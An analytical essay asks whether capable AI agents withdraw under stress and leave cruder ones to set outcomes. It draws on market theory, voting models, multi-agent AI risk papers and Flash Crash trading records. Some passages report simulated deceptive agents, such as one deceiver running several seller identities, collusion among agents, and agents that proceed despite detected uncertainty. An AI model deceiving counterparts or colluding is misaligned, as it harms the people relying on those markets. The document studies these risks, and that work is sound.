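# Do capable AI agents withdraw under stress and leave cruder agents to decide outcomes?

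## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own to pursue goals, increasingly trade, bid, negotiate and vote alongside one another. The agents in a group often differ in capability, aims or design. One worry about such mixed populations is that the most capable agents will see the danger when conditions turn uncertain and stop taking part. Simpler agents, or agents whose aims their users would reject, would carry on and decide what happens just when good decisions matter most. The idea comes from financial markets, where firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell have sometimes pulled back during crashes.

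Prediction markets offer a small example of the worry. People trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, and someone has to rule on whether it did. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes a system in which three AI agents must each answer yes or no. If all three agree, the contract settles automatically. If they split two to one, the question goes to review. The paper proposes letting agents abstain when the evidence is thin, provided that two abstentions and a single yes also trigger a review. Suppose a designer dropped that condition and counted only the votes cast. If two agents noticed that evidence was missing and abstained, the contract would settle on the yes vote of the agent that failed to notice.

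Abstention would also help somewhat there. A substantial part of the system's errors were unanimous wrong answers, which look exactly like unanimous right ones, and an abstention would have sent some of them to a human. So withdrawal isn't always harmful, and its effect depends largely on how the rules handle a missing answer.

### The four links

The claim is a chain, and it needs every link to hold:

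1. The cost link: stress, a period in which losses, uncertainty or conflict rise well above their usual level, makes taking part more costly.
2. The withdrawal link: more capable agents respond by pulling back sooner or further than others.
3. The remainder link: the agents that stay are mostly crude or misaligned.
4. The outcome link: those agents decide the outcome, and decide it worse.

Chains of claims like this are less likely to be true than they seem. If each of the four links has a 70 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the whole claim has about a 24 percent chance.

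Different evidence would disprove each link. The cost link fails if stress raises the rewards of taking part more than the risks, as it might for a trader who can charge much more for the same service when markets are under stress.

To refute the claim that capable agents withdraw under stress, one would need records that identify the participants and show that the capable ones cut back no earlier and no more than the rest. A fall in total activity cannot confirm or refute the claim, because it does not show which agents left.

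Capable agents can withdraw under stress without leaving cruder agents to decide outcomes. If ten of fifty capable agents leave, the remaining forty may have enough spare capacity to take over what the ten did. New capable agents may also join, attracted by the better terms available after others leave.

The claim about outcomes requires that the crude agents that remain decide what happens, and that the result is worse than if the capable agents had stayed. The first condition fails if a rule halts the system or a person takes over. The second is hard to test because stress itself makes outcomes worse. A fair test would compare outcomes under the same stress with the capable agents still present, and historical cases rarely allow that comparison.

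### How a market works, and how it empties

Most of the evidence on these links comes from exchanges. A modern exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks), each with a price and a quantity. An incoming order trades with the best-priced offer first. A market maker posts offers on both sides and earns the spread, the gap between its buying and selling prices. Liquidity is the ease of trading a given amount quickly without moving the price much, and market makers supply much of it.

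According to Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, high-frequency trading (HFT) firms had taken over market making on most venues by the late 2000s. Their programs trade and cancel orders within fractions of a second. Early evidence on these firms was largely favourable, as spreads narrowed and quoted prices became more informative.

A market maker constantly faces adverse selection, which means that an open offer tends to attract mostly people who know it is a bad deal for whoever made it. If a share is worth $100 and a market maker buys at $99.99 and sells at $100.01, each trade with an ordinary customer earns the market maker a cent. But if a trader who knows the share is really worth $101 buys at $100.01, the market maker loses 99 cents, which takes 99 ordinary trades of the same size to earn back. The spread, the gap between the buying and selling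 prices, has to cover such losses, and the old spread is no longer enough if informed traders become more common.

Now suppose the bids for that share look like this:

| Who is bidding | Price | Shares wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Market maker A | $99.99 | 2,000 |
| Market maker B | $99.97 | 2,000 |
| An investor's order, left standing since last week | $96.00 | 5,000 |

Suppose an order to sell 3,000 shares arrives. With everyone present, A buys 2,000 and B buys 1,000, and the price barely moves. If A and B have both cancelled, all 3,000 shares sell at $96, a drop of 4 percent, though nothing about the company has changed. The investor's week-old instruction sets that price, even though the investor has no bad aims and may not be watching the market. If only A has cancelled, B buys 2,000 shares and the last 1,000 still sell at $96. How many capable traders have to leave before a crude order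 sets the price depends on how much the others offer to buy and how much someone wants to sell.

Cancelling is only one way to withdraw. Market maker A could also stay on worse terms, bidding $99.00 and asking $101.00. It could keep its prices but offer to buy only 100 shares instead of 2,000. Or it could switch sides and start selling to B, using liquidity instead of supplying it. Each form shows up differently in the data. A market maker that switches sides may trade more than before, so a study that only counts trades would record it as an active participant. One that widens its spread would still be included in any count of participants.

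AI agents outside markets have similar options. They can decline a task, ask for more in return, take on a smaller part of it, or stop helping a joint effort and profit from its problems instead.

Choosing to withdraw also differs from being forced out by bankruptcy. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a market in which five firms run by language models compete to sell one product, and any firm whose cash falls below zero has to leave for good, whether or not it would choose to. The paper also simulates a used-car market in which one deceiver runs several of the twelve seller identities. Buyers there chose to make fewer bids, from roughly ten per round down to six, as the deceiver's identities rose from three to nine. The claim is about choices of that sort, although a market that loses its members to bankruptcy may end up in much the same state.

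### What "capable" means

Here, capability means how well an agent predicts, reasons and acts. Discussions of markets often use the word to include speed and private information as well, but capability, speed and private information don't always occur together.

Speed matters even when everyone knows the same thing. When public news changes the value of a share, every standing offer goes stale, and the first trader to reach the exchange can take it before its owner cancels. Aldridge, following work by Eric Budish and colleagues, calls this a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm has to buy faster equipment to avoid losing such races, and competition then removes the gains. A fast firm may therefore be first out of a falling market because its cancellations arrive first, and that would be little evidence of how a slow but thoughtful agent behaves.

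Private information is what an agent has seen, and judgement is how it uses that information, including how well it gauges its own uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a benchmark by Yeke and colleagues in which robotic agents showed a "yes-man" pattern: they went ahead despite uncertainty about what they perceived and what was physically possible. This can happen even when the model detects the problem, because the part of the system that picks actions may fail to use the model's uncertainty signal. Such an agent is well informed but does not withdraw, so the withdrawal part of the claim requires agents that both detect trouble and act on it.

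The value of capability also depends on the rules. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, simulated a prediction market with strong agents, weak agents and slow traders, which separates skill from speed. In one version, Claude models read the news. When the market paid for new evidence, people represented by the stronger model, Sonnet, earned 12.5 more per episode, in the simulation's own units of profit, than people represented by the weaker one, Haiku. When it paid for every report, including repeats, the gap shrank to 2.9, which is less than the margin of error. These figures measure profit, not participation, but if a change in the payment rule can reduce the better agent's advantage this much, it might also change that agent's reasons to stay or go.

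The claim also covers agents that are "crude" or "misaligned", which are different traits. A crude agent follows a simple fixed rule or judges its own uncertainty poorly, but it may have good aims, like the sleeping investor. A misaligned agent pursues aims that its users or society would reject, and it may be highly capable. A skilled agent with bad aims may find a crisis attractive because confusion gives it cover. If it stays while other skilled agents leave, the remaining group is worse, but the agents were selected by their aims rather than their capability.

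### Three rival possibilities

Crude agents might be the first to withdraw under stress, leaving more capable agents to decide outcomes. Some crude agents follow rules such as "sell everything after a 5 percent loss", and some have so little money that a small loss would put them out of business. A capable agent can work out how much extra to charge for the added risk and stay in the market at that price.

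Alternatively, capable and crude agents might all withdraw together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that synchronisation can cause instability, when many agents with similar strategies react to the same signal at once. It adds that the problem could grow much larger if a few leading models underlie a vast number of seemingly different agents. Copies of one model differ little in capability, so capability would do little to determine which of them left. A mass exit could be as damaging as the one in the claim, but the remedy would be more variety among the agents rather than special inducements for the most capable ones.

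Capability might also make no difference, and *Agent Bazaar* gives this view some support. In the same market, with each customer comparing three shops, 87 percent of firms went bankrupt when run by Gemini 3 Flash, 67 percent when run by GPT-5.4, and none when run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Karten and colleagues found that the severity of failure varied by model and not by size, and that a 9-billion-parameter model they trained for the purpose outperformed all the larger ones they tested. They conclude that the capacity to keep a market stable is independent of general capability. However, they ran each setting only three times, and the three large models are fairly close in general ability, so comparing them is little help in predicting the effect of a wide gap. The small trained model is better evidence because it shows that training aimed at good conduct in a market can produce it without greater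 size.

### How the market analogy reached AI safety

Hammond and colleagues wrote the fullest catalogue of what can go wrong among many AI agents. They distinguish three failure modes by what the agents want. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate despite sharing a goal. In conflict, they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate when people wanted them to compete. Seven risk factors can lead to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group acquiring goals or abilities that no member has), and multi-agent security. They also note that some dangers come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability rather than their objectives, which is close to the distinction between crude and misaligned agents.

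Hammond and colleagues use the market analogy in discussing destabilising dynamics. Their main example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed within minutes. They treat it as a feedback loop in which each program's trades changed the conditions that the other programs were reacting to, too fast for people to step in. They do not say that the more capable programs withdrew and left the rest to set prices, and none of the more than thirty risk instances in their overview describes this. Where they do connect risk to capability, they expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems improve, and warn that conflict and collusion may get worse.

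Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) take the analogy further in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that human-level general intelligence may first appear in a network of narrower agents that trade skills and services, and that people should therefore govern such networks as markets, using tools such as circuit breakers, which halt activity when a threshold is crossed. They also warn of adverse selection. Rigorous safety checks use computing power and time, so safer agents may lose business to agents that skip them. This resembles the remainder link, since the better-behaved agents end up with a smaller share. But the pressure comes from everyday competition rather than stress, and it sorts agents by how safe they are. The paper does not state the capability-dependent claim either.

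*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) measures adverse selection among AI agents. Its simulation framework, SWARM, estimates the probability that each proposed interaction is beneficial, then subtracts the average for rejected interactions from the average for accepted ones. A negative result means that the accepted interactions were, on average, less likely to be beneficial than the rejected ones. The main experiments use scripted agents labeled by type, such as honest, opportunistic, deceptive and cautious. These labels describe conduct rather than ability, so the experiments are more relevant to misaligned agents than to crude ones.

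*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) makes the closest claim to this one. It presents exit by agents as a new risk beyond those catalogued by Hammond and colleagues. Some agents come to distrust the others and log off, which can lower the system's performance or bring it down. Its example is a future welfare office where AI agents act for both the state and its citizens. People whom the system has wrongly marked as high-risk apply for less, the system treats the drop in applications as a drop in need, and budgets shrink. This is a thought experiment, though it draws on real welfare scandals in the Netherlands and Australia. It adds a mechanism that the order book does not show, in which the remaining agents can mistake an absence for information and act on it. In this scenario, people leave out of distrust, and those who leave are the ones the system has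 treated worst, whatever their capability.

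## Why would a better-informed agent leave when uncertainty rises?

The main economic explanation is adverse selection. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that adverse selection creates a spread even when the dealer has no costs, is indifferent to risk and makes no profit on average. They also showed that informed traders can become so common that no spread lets the dealer break even.

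### How informed traders close a market

Suppose an asset is equally likely to turn out to be worth 110 or 90. A share *m* of traders know which, and they buy if it is 110 and sell if it is 90. The other traders don't know and trade for other reasons, such as needing cash, so half of them buy and half sell. Traders arrive one at a time, and the dealer cannot tell who is informed.

A purchase is a clue about the value. If the asset is worth 110, the next trader is a buyer with probability *m* + (1 − *m*)/2, which equals (1 + *m*)/2. If it is worth 90, only uninformed traders buy, and the probability is (1 − *m*)/2. The two values were equally likely beforehand, so after a purchase the chance of 110 is (1 + *m*)/2, and the asset's expected value is

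110 × (1 + *m*)/2 + 90 × (1 − *m*)/2 = 100 + 10*m*.

A dealer who sells at that price breaks even. The same reasoning gives a break-even buying price of 100 − 10*m*. The dealer quotes 99 and 101 if one trader in ten is informed, but has to quote 95 and 105 if half are.

The dealer recovers its losses to informed traders from uninformed ones, who can refuse to trade. If uninformed buyers will pay at most 103, they stop buying once *m* passes 0.3, because the break-even selling price is then above 103. Only informed buyers remain, and the dealer would lose on every sale to them, so it stops selling.

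In Glosten and Milgrom's example, a share is worth either 1 or 11, and uninformed traders buy less as the price rises. If insiders make up 30 percent of traders, there may be no selling price at which the dealer breaks even, although there is still a workable buying price. They point out that a closed market tends to stay closed. Insiders' knowledge reaches everyone else through trading, so without trades the dealer learns nothing and remains at the same disadvantage. The market reopens only when the insiders leave or their information gets out some other way.

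If trading continues, however, the dealer also learns faster when there are more insiders. In a version of the example where uninformed traders buy and sell at any price, raising the share of insiders from 10 to 20 percent roughly doubles the spread for any given dealer beliefs. But the price then needs only about a quarter as many trades to reflect the insiders' information. A jump in informed trading that doesn't close the market might therefore cause only a brief period of bad prices.

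"Better-informed" here has to mean better informed about *m*, not about the asset's value. The dealer in this model withdraws because some of its customers know more about that value than it does. Glosten and Milgrom note that if the dealer knew more than all of them, it would buy and sell at the same price, since no customer could exploit it. Knowing the asset's value is thus a reason to stay. A dealer leaves because it knows *m*, or at least notices that *m* has risen, perhaps from an unusual burst of trading, and an agent can be very good at noticing this with no idea what the asset is worth.

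### When only one dealer notices

Glosten and Milgrom assume that dealers know how likely they are to meet an insider. Suppose instead that two dealers are both quoting 99 and 101 when *m* jumps from 0.1 to 0.5, and only one of them notices. The alert dealer moves to 95 and 105, or leaves if uninformed traders won't trade at those prices. The other keeps quoting 99 and 101, which are now the best prices available, so it gets all the trades. Half are with informed traders, and it loses 9 on each. It earns an average of 1 on each of the others, so overall it loses an average of 4 per trade.

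The dealer who understood the situation has stopped setting the price, and the dealer who missed it now sets the price alone. This fits the claim that capable agents withdraw and leave cruder ones to decide outcomes, but it leaves open whether the withdrawal does harm. Uninformed traders benefit for a while, because they get a narrower spread than the alert dealer would offer.

A dealer with 400 in capital lasts about 100 trades if it sees each loss immediately, which could take only seconds on a modern exchange. If losses appear only when the asset's true value becomes public, the dealer may keep trading until then without knowing it is ruined.

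The inattentive dealer might also learn. Say the asset is really worth 110, and the dealer adjusts its prices after each trade but still believes that only one trader in ten is informed. Purchases will outnumber sales by three to one, so every two trades bring one net purchase on average. A dealer who knows that half the traders are informed triples its odds on 110 with each net purchase and reaches nine to one after about 4 trades. The inattentive dealer multiplies its odds by only 11/9 each time, so it needs about 22 trades to reach the same odds.

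So a crude agent can keep setting prices for long only if it has ample capital, sees its losses late or cannot learn, or if new crude agents keep replacing the ones that fail. A long period of crude price-setting is therefore less likely than the static example suggests, but even a short one could do damage if other agents act on the prices.

Market makers may also leave when nobody has an information advantage. *Liquidity Effects of Trading Frequency* (Gayduk and Nadtochiy, 2015) models traders who all start with the same information. When trading is frequent enough, even a slight expectation that the price will rise or fall can make them stop quoting or move their quotes far away, although they have plenty of shares to sell. Adverse selection arises because traders have to post their offers before they see the incoming orders. This pressure comes from the rules and speed of trading and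 isn't specific to more capable traders.

### Losing the money to stay

Dealers in Glosten and Milgrom's model have unlimited cash and shares, so they never have to leave for lack of money. Most real traders borrow. A trader can borrow against a share it buys, but not for the full price, and must cover the rest, called the margin, with its own capital. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) models lenders who set margins large enough to cover all but the rarest price moves. If these lenders judge risk from recent prices, they demand larger margins when prices swing more. When share prices crashed in October 1987, the margin on a futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000. Whatever it thought of the price, a trader with $1.5 million could hold 300 contracts at the old margin but only 100 at the new one.

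Forced selling can then cause more forced selling in two ways. It moves prices, which leads lenders to raise margins again, and it causes losses on traders' remaining positions, which reduces their capital. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's numerical example, the fair value of an asset has just dropped from 130 to 120, customers want to sell 30 units, and the traders who could buy them have 900 in capital. The price can settle at either 120 or about 94, because a bigger fall raises margins and stops traders from buying enough to prevent it. If the traders lose 150 of their capital elsewhere, the price can no longer settle at 120.

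Higher margins hit skilled and unskilled traders alike, so the lender's knowledge matters more than theirs. A lender who knows that a price is low only because buyers are late will lower the margin, since the trader stands to profit from the rebound, but one who sees only the price may mistake the shortage of buyers for lasting danger and raise the margin. A firm's own risk limits can have the same effect as higher margins if they shrink the permitted position whenever volatility rises. Skill helps mostly in advance, because the best policy in the model is to keep a buffer of unused capital, which lets a trader hold out longer.

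In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) give a reason why loss of funding could fall hardest on the capable. Arbitrageurs are specialists who buy underpriced assets and sell overpriced ones, mostly with other people's money. Their investors cannot follow the strategy, so they judge it by results. When an underpriced asset gets cheaper, the arbitrageur reports a loss just as the expected return improves. Investors cannot tell bad luck from poor skill, so some withdraw their money.

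They illustrate this with an asset that is certain to be worth 1 in the end. Pessimism among other traders has pushed its price down to 0.90, and arbitrageurs have put all their funds, 0.20, into it. When the pessimism deepens, the price falls to 0.7636, and losses and withdrawals leave the arbitrageurs with 0.1636. Anyone who buys now will earn 31 percent, compared with 11 percent before, yet the arbitrageurs are selling. They sell only a little, reducing their share of the asset from 22.2 percent to 21.4 percent. If investors had topped the funds back up to 0.20, the price would have been 0.80.

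One result in the same example counts against the idea that capable agents withdraw under stress. If arbitrageurs think the chance of deeper pessimism is above 35 percent, they hold back some cash at the start. Above 39 percent, they hold back enough to buy more of the asset when the price falls. Expecting trouble therefore leads these arbitrageurs to increase their holdings during the fall, whereas it led the alert dealer to leave the market.

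Shleifer and Vishny raise several objections to their own argument. Investors may be slow to withdraw, funds may have other holdings that are doing well, and some arbitrageurs have money that does not depend on recent results. Funds with long records should also lose fewer investors than new ones. Shleifer and Vishny reply that lenders can demand repayment faster than investors can leave, and that by the time a mispricing is extreme, most specialists in that market have already committed their money. Outsiders with cash usually lack the expertise to replace them. This reply is plausible for narrow, specialised markets but weaker for a large stock market, where many firms understand the same assets.

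### Losing sight of the market

A shortage of liquidity normally corrects itself, because high trading costs deter people who want to trade and attract those who can profit by supplying liquidity. Sometimes the shortage makes itself worse instead, which *Market opacity and fragility* (Cespa and Vives, 2026) attributes to traders' inability to see one another's orders.

Much of the liquidity in modern markets comes from firms, such as hedge funds, that are not official dealers and trade when they see an opportunity. These firms can buy against heavy selling if they can see it. If they can't, they may need to sell for their own reasons, which adds to the pressure. The dealers then have to absorb all the selling, and the cost of trading rises. In a sufficiently opaque market, that rise can sustain itself, and the market may then have both a liquid and an illiquid equilibrium. Losing a few dealers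 who are normally always present, for instance to a cyberattack, can cause a sudden collapse. Cespa and Vives point to 24 August 2015, when unreliable price data kept arbitrageurs away and the prices of two very similar US share funds, which normally move together, were at one point $21 apart.

In opaque markets, firms with a poor view of the order flow hold back, while the dealers who are always there keep trading. This is the opposite of the claim that better-informed agents leave. A highly skilled fund may still leave because its data feed is bad, while a mediocre dealer with a good feed stays.

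### Waiting for more information

Agents can also hold back because they will know more later. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, showed that investors should commit to something they can't undo only when the cost of waiting exceeds the value of the information they would gain.

Suppose a project costs 100 and will turn out to be worth either 150 or 70, with equal chance. Investing now gains 10 on average. An investor who can wait a year, learn the project's value, and invest only if it is 150 gains 50 half the time, or 25 on average, ignoring interest and the lost year. If uncertainty rises so that the project will be worth either 170 or 50, investing now still gains 10 on average, but waiting gains 35. McDonald and Siegel, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions it can be best to wait until a project's benefits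 are twice its cost.

This reason does separate capable agents from crude ones. An agent that follows the rule "invest if benefits exceed costs" goes ahead in both cases, while an agent that understands the value of waiting holds off. But an agent that already knows how the project will turn out gains nothing by waiting. As with the dealers, agents withdraw because they recognise their own ignorance, and they would act if they had the knowledge they lack.

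When several agents face the same decision, each can also learn from what the others do. Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, found that this inclines everyone to wait, because whoever moves reveals what it knows. In a model by Wagner (2018), how long an agent waits is a noisy signal to the others. Zhang (1997), in *Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades*, studied agents who each know privately how good their information is, and found that they delay for a time and then suddenly rush to invest. The incentive to wait therefore explains a pause better than a lasting exit, and it matters most where a decision is hard to reverse. It better explains why an AI agent would hesitate to delete a database than why one would hesitate to quote prices it can change a moment later.

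### When the less informed step aside

Voting theory predicts nearly the opposite. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) shows that less informed voters may prefer to abstain and leave the decision to those who know more, even if voting takes no effort or money.

In their example, voters choose between keeping the status quo and adopting an alternative. They all prefer the alternative if it is cheap and the status quo if the alternative is expensive. At least one voter knows whether it is cheap or expensive. The others know only that it has a 90 percent chance of being expensive.

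Uninformed voters do best to abstain, even when they are 90 percent sure that the status quo is right, because a vote matters only if it changes the result. Suppose all the uninformed vote for the status quo. One of their votes can then change the result only if someone else has voted for the alternative, and only informed voters who know the alternative is cheap would do that. An uninformed vote for the status quo therefore changes the result only when the status quo is the wrong choice. If the uninformed all voted for the alternative instead, each of them would want to switch back.

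The full model adds partisans, who vote for their side whatever the facts. Uninformed independents first vote in just sufficient numbers to cancel out the larger partisan camp's advantage, and the rest abstain. In a large election, the share of the electorate that abstains is

*p*(1 − *q*) − *d*,

where *p* is the share of independents, *q* is the fraction of them who are informed and *d* is the gap between the two partisan camps. Feddersen and Pesendorfer take partisan camps of 36 and 28 percent, with 36 percent independents, a tenth of whom are informed. About 24 percent of the electorate then abstains, and informed independents, who are less than 4 percent of it, decide the result. If half the independents were informed, only 10 percent of the electorate would abstain. So if a crisis leaves fewer people who know what is going on, abstention rises in this model too, but it is the uninformed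 who leave. As the electorate grows, the chance that it picks the same winner as a fully informed electorate approaches certainty.

People in experiments behave roughly like this. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* reports that individuals varied and did not fully cancel out partisan votes, but that turnout, margins of victory and decision quality closely followed the theory.

The prediction does depend on voters knowing how well informed they are compared with the others. *Aggregating Information by Voting* argues that the decision to vote turns on this comparison, so someone might sensibly vote in a small group and abstain in a large one. An overconfident crude agent would misjudge how it compares, and may be the one that does not abstain.

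### Private loss or shared payoff

The two predictions differ because of who bears the consequences. A dealer who trades with an insider takes the whole loss and gets almost none of the benefit that a working market gives other people, so a dealer who notices the danger has a reason to leave. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's election, voters give up nothing by voting, and the independents all want the same result. An independent's only reason to abstain is that the decision will be better without their vote, which is true of the least informed.

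Suppose ten agents will share a benefit of 100 equally if a joint decision turns out well. A capable agent's help raises the chance of that by 20 percentage points, which is worth 20 to the group but only 2 to the agent. If the agent cares only about its own return, it takes part when its share of the gain exceeds its own expected loss. It stays if that loss is 1. If stress raises the loss to 5, it leaves, and the group gives up an expected benefit of 20 so that one member can avoid an expected loss of 5. A crude agent that still estimates the loss at 1 has no new reason to leave. Stress can therefore drive out the more perceptive agents first when the expected loss is large and hard to see.

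A team of AI agents rewarded with one joint score is closer to the election, and a team in which each agent is penalized for its own mistakes is closer to the market. But a joint score is not always enough to keep decisions with the better-informed agents. The three AI agents in the prediction-market example shared a goal, yet the two perceptive ones could leave the ruling to the third by abstaining. Abstaining is sensible in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model because the remaining voters are better informed. An agent that expects them to be less informed should vote or ask for a review.

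Misaligned agents complicate both predictions. They resemble the partisans, who never abstain because no fact would change what they want. If there are enough independents, some can offset the partisans, and the informed ones still decide the outcome. But if one partisan camp outnumbers the other by more than the total number of independents, it almost always wins a large election, however much the independents know.

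## Who stopped trading in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, and who set the prices?

The Flash Crash is the best-documented case of liquidity vanishing from a modern market. US share prices had been falling all day on worries about European debt. Shortly after 2:40 p.m. New York time, they dropped by more than 5 percent within minutes, then recovered most of that within about half an hour. No news explained the drop. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the crash that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the staff's account at length and adds an analysis of who traded, using records that identify every account in the market where the crash began.

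The crash involved two collapses, and different participants withdrew in each. One hit stock index futures and ended at 2:45 p.m. The other hit individual shares and got worse just as the futures began to recover.

### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. It trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where nobody has a duty to quote prices. According to the joint report, standing offers to buy had already fallen by more than half by 2:30 p.m., from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion, before the sale usually blamed for the crash.

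At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. NBC5 carried a report, based on an internal exchange document, that named the seller as Waddell & Reed. The CFTC's chairman told Congress there was no suggestion that the seller had done anything wrong.

The company used a program set to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled. If 20,000 contracts had traded in the last minute, the program was set to sell 1,800 in the next. That is reasonable when heavy volume means plenty of buyers. On 6 May much of the volume came from HFTs passing the same contracts among themselves, so the program sped up although few new buyers had arrived. The company had made a similar sale within the previous year, using people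 as well as programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts selling. HFTs are among the first buyers and build up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | HFTs sell about 2,000 contracts. The futures price falls about 3 percent. |
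| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | HFTs trade more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but add only about 200 to their holdings. |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of offers to buy remain, under 1 percent of the morning level. The exchange pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the futures price soon starts to rise. |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Many individual shares and funds keep falling, a few of them to one cent. |
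| About 2:51 | The program finishes its sale. |
| 3:08 | The futures price is almost back to its level before the drop. |

Traders watching the spread had almost no warning. Duffy (2010), who chaired the exchange's parent company, told the US Senate that the spread stayed at one tick, the smallest step the exchange allows, for most of the hour. Then the price dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2 percent, in half a second on the sale of only 1,100 contracts, and the spread widened to 26 ticks for less than a millisecond. The quantity behind the best prices had disappeared. Traders had cancelled some of those offers and sellers had used up others, but the fall in quantity does not show how much each contributed.

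Stop orders caused the last 6 points of that drop. A stop order is an instruction, left in advance, to sell once the price falls to a set level. Stop orders for about 400 contracts traded within 5 milliseconds. The exchange had a safeguard that paused trading when a chain of stop orders threatened to move the price too far. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause, but no orders could be filled.

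Buyers came back after a five-second pause in trading. Trading restarted slightly higher, at 1,056.75 points, and the price then climbed to 1,097. Anyone who bought one contract at the restart and sold it at 1,097 made about $2,000.

The fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. It sold the other 40,000 afterwards, mostly while the price was rising. The same crude rule did little harm once there were enough buyers, so the program's selling cannot explain the crash by itself.

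### What the trading records show

Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. They defined intermediaries as accounts that bought and sold all day but kept their holdings small. An intermediary's end-of-day position had to average no more than 5 percent of what it had traded that day, and its holdings could vary only slightly from minute to minute. They called the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. They applied the tests for intermediaries to the three days before the crash, so an account that behaved differently on 6 May stayed in its group.

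Fundamental Buyers and Sellers were accounts whose holdings changed over the day by at least 15 percent of their trading volume, as a pension fund's might. Small Traders traded fewer than ten contracts. All other accounts were Opportunistic Traders, a mixed group that included arbitrageurs working across several markets.

| Group | Accounts, 3–5 May (daily average) | Accounts, 6 May | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
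|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | 15 | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market Makers | 189 | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental Buyers | 1,013 | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental Sellers | 1,088 | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic Traders | 3,504 | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small Traders | 6,065 | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

High Frequency Traders traded more on 6 May, going from about 820,000 contracts a day to nearly 1.5 million. Total volume more than doubled, and their share of it fell by almost 6 percentage points because others, chiefly Opportunistic Traders, increased their trading even more. These figures cover the whole day, so High Frequency Traders may still have stopped trading briefly during the worst minutes.

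Kirilenko and colleagues compared each group's buying and selling with price changes second by second. In ordinary trading, Market Makers as a group bought about 15 contracts net in any second when the price fell by one tick, which helped to slow the fall. High Frequency Traders sold about 31 net. While the price was collapsing on 6 May, the Market Makers' immediate buying shrank to about one contract per tick, and much of their response seems to have come several seconds later. High Frequency Traders sold about 33 per tick, nearly the same as in ordinary trading.

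The slower intermediaries changed their behaviour while the fastest carried on as before, which is the main evidence against the claim that the most capable agents withdraw first. But the estimate for the High Frequency Traders is imprecise because the fall lasted less than 14 minutes. Its margin of error runs from roughly 19 to 47 contracts, which rules out a complete stop but not a substantial change.

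Traders who carried on as before did not necessarily help. In a 2011 draft of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that High Frequency Traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. The published abstract says only that these traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. Both can be true, because selling into small dips does little damage on a normal day but much more when everyone else is selling too. Just before the pause, these firms sold off about 2,000 contracts while the price was still falling. Market Makers kept what they had bought until after the pause.

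The High Frequency Traders were capable in that they were fast and good at very short-term prediction, though this may have little to do with knowing what the index is worth. They traded about 30 times as often as a typical Market Maker, and on the three earlier days the price rose by an average of 17 percent of a tick in the second after they had been net buyers. They normally made about 34 percent of the purchases that took up a standing offer at the best selling price, but 58 percent just before that price rose. Kirilenko and colleagues see this as a sign that these firms often take stale offers before slower traders can cancel them.

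The records include completed trades but not unfilled orders. This is a serious gap for the question of withdrawal, because a firm that switched from supplying liquidity to using it would still look fully active. There is some evidence that High Frequency Traders kept supplying liquidity. Their standing bids accounted for 34 percent of purchases at the best buying price on the earlier days and 30 percent on 6 May, though these figures too are averages over the whole day.

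### Long-term buyers and arbitrageurs

Fundamental Buyers also stayed in the futures market. The joint report estimates that between 2:32 and 2:45 they bought about 50,000 contracts net, ten times as many as in the same minutes of the previous three days. Fundamental Sellers sold more than 80,000, about fifteen times as many as they had in those minutes of the previous three days.

Those figures leave out would-be buyers who stayed away. Kirilenko and colleagues classed accounts as Fundamental Buyers based on their trades that day, so an investor who planned to buy but held off when the price plunged would not be counted.

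Someone had to hold the difference of more than 30,000 contracts, at least for a while, and Opportunistic Traders took most of it. High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts and Market Makers never more than 1,500, much the same as on the days before. Many of these Opportunistic Traders were probably arbitrageurs, who bought futures and at the same moment sold either the shares in the index or SPY, a large fund that holds those shares and trades like a share. Their trades gave the futures market more buyers but also moved the selling into the stock market.

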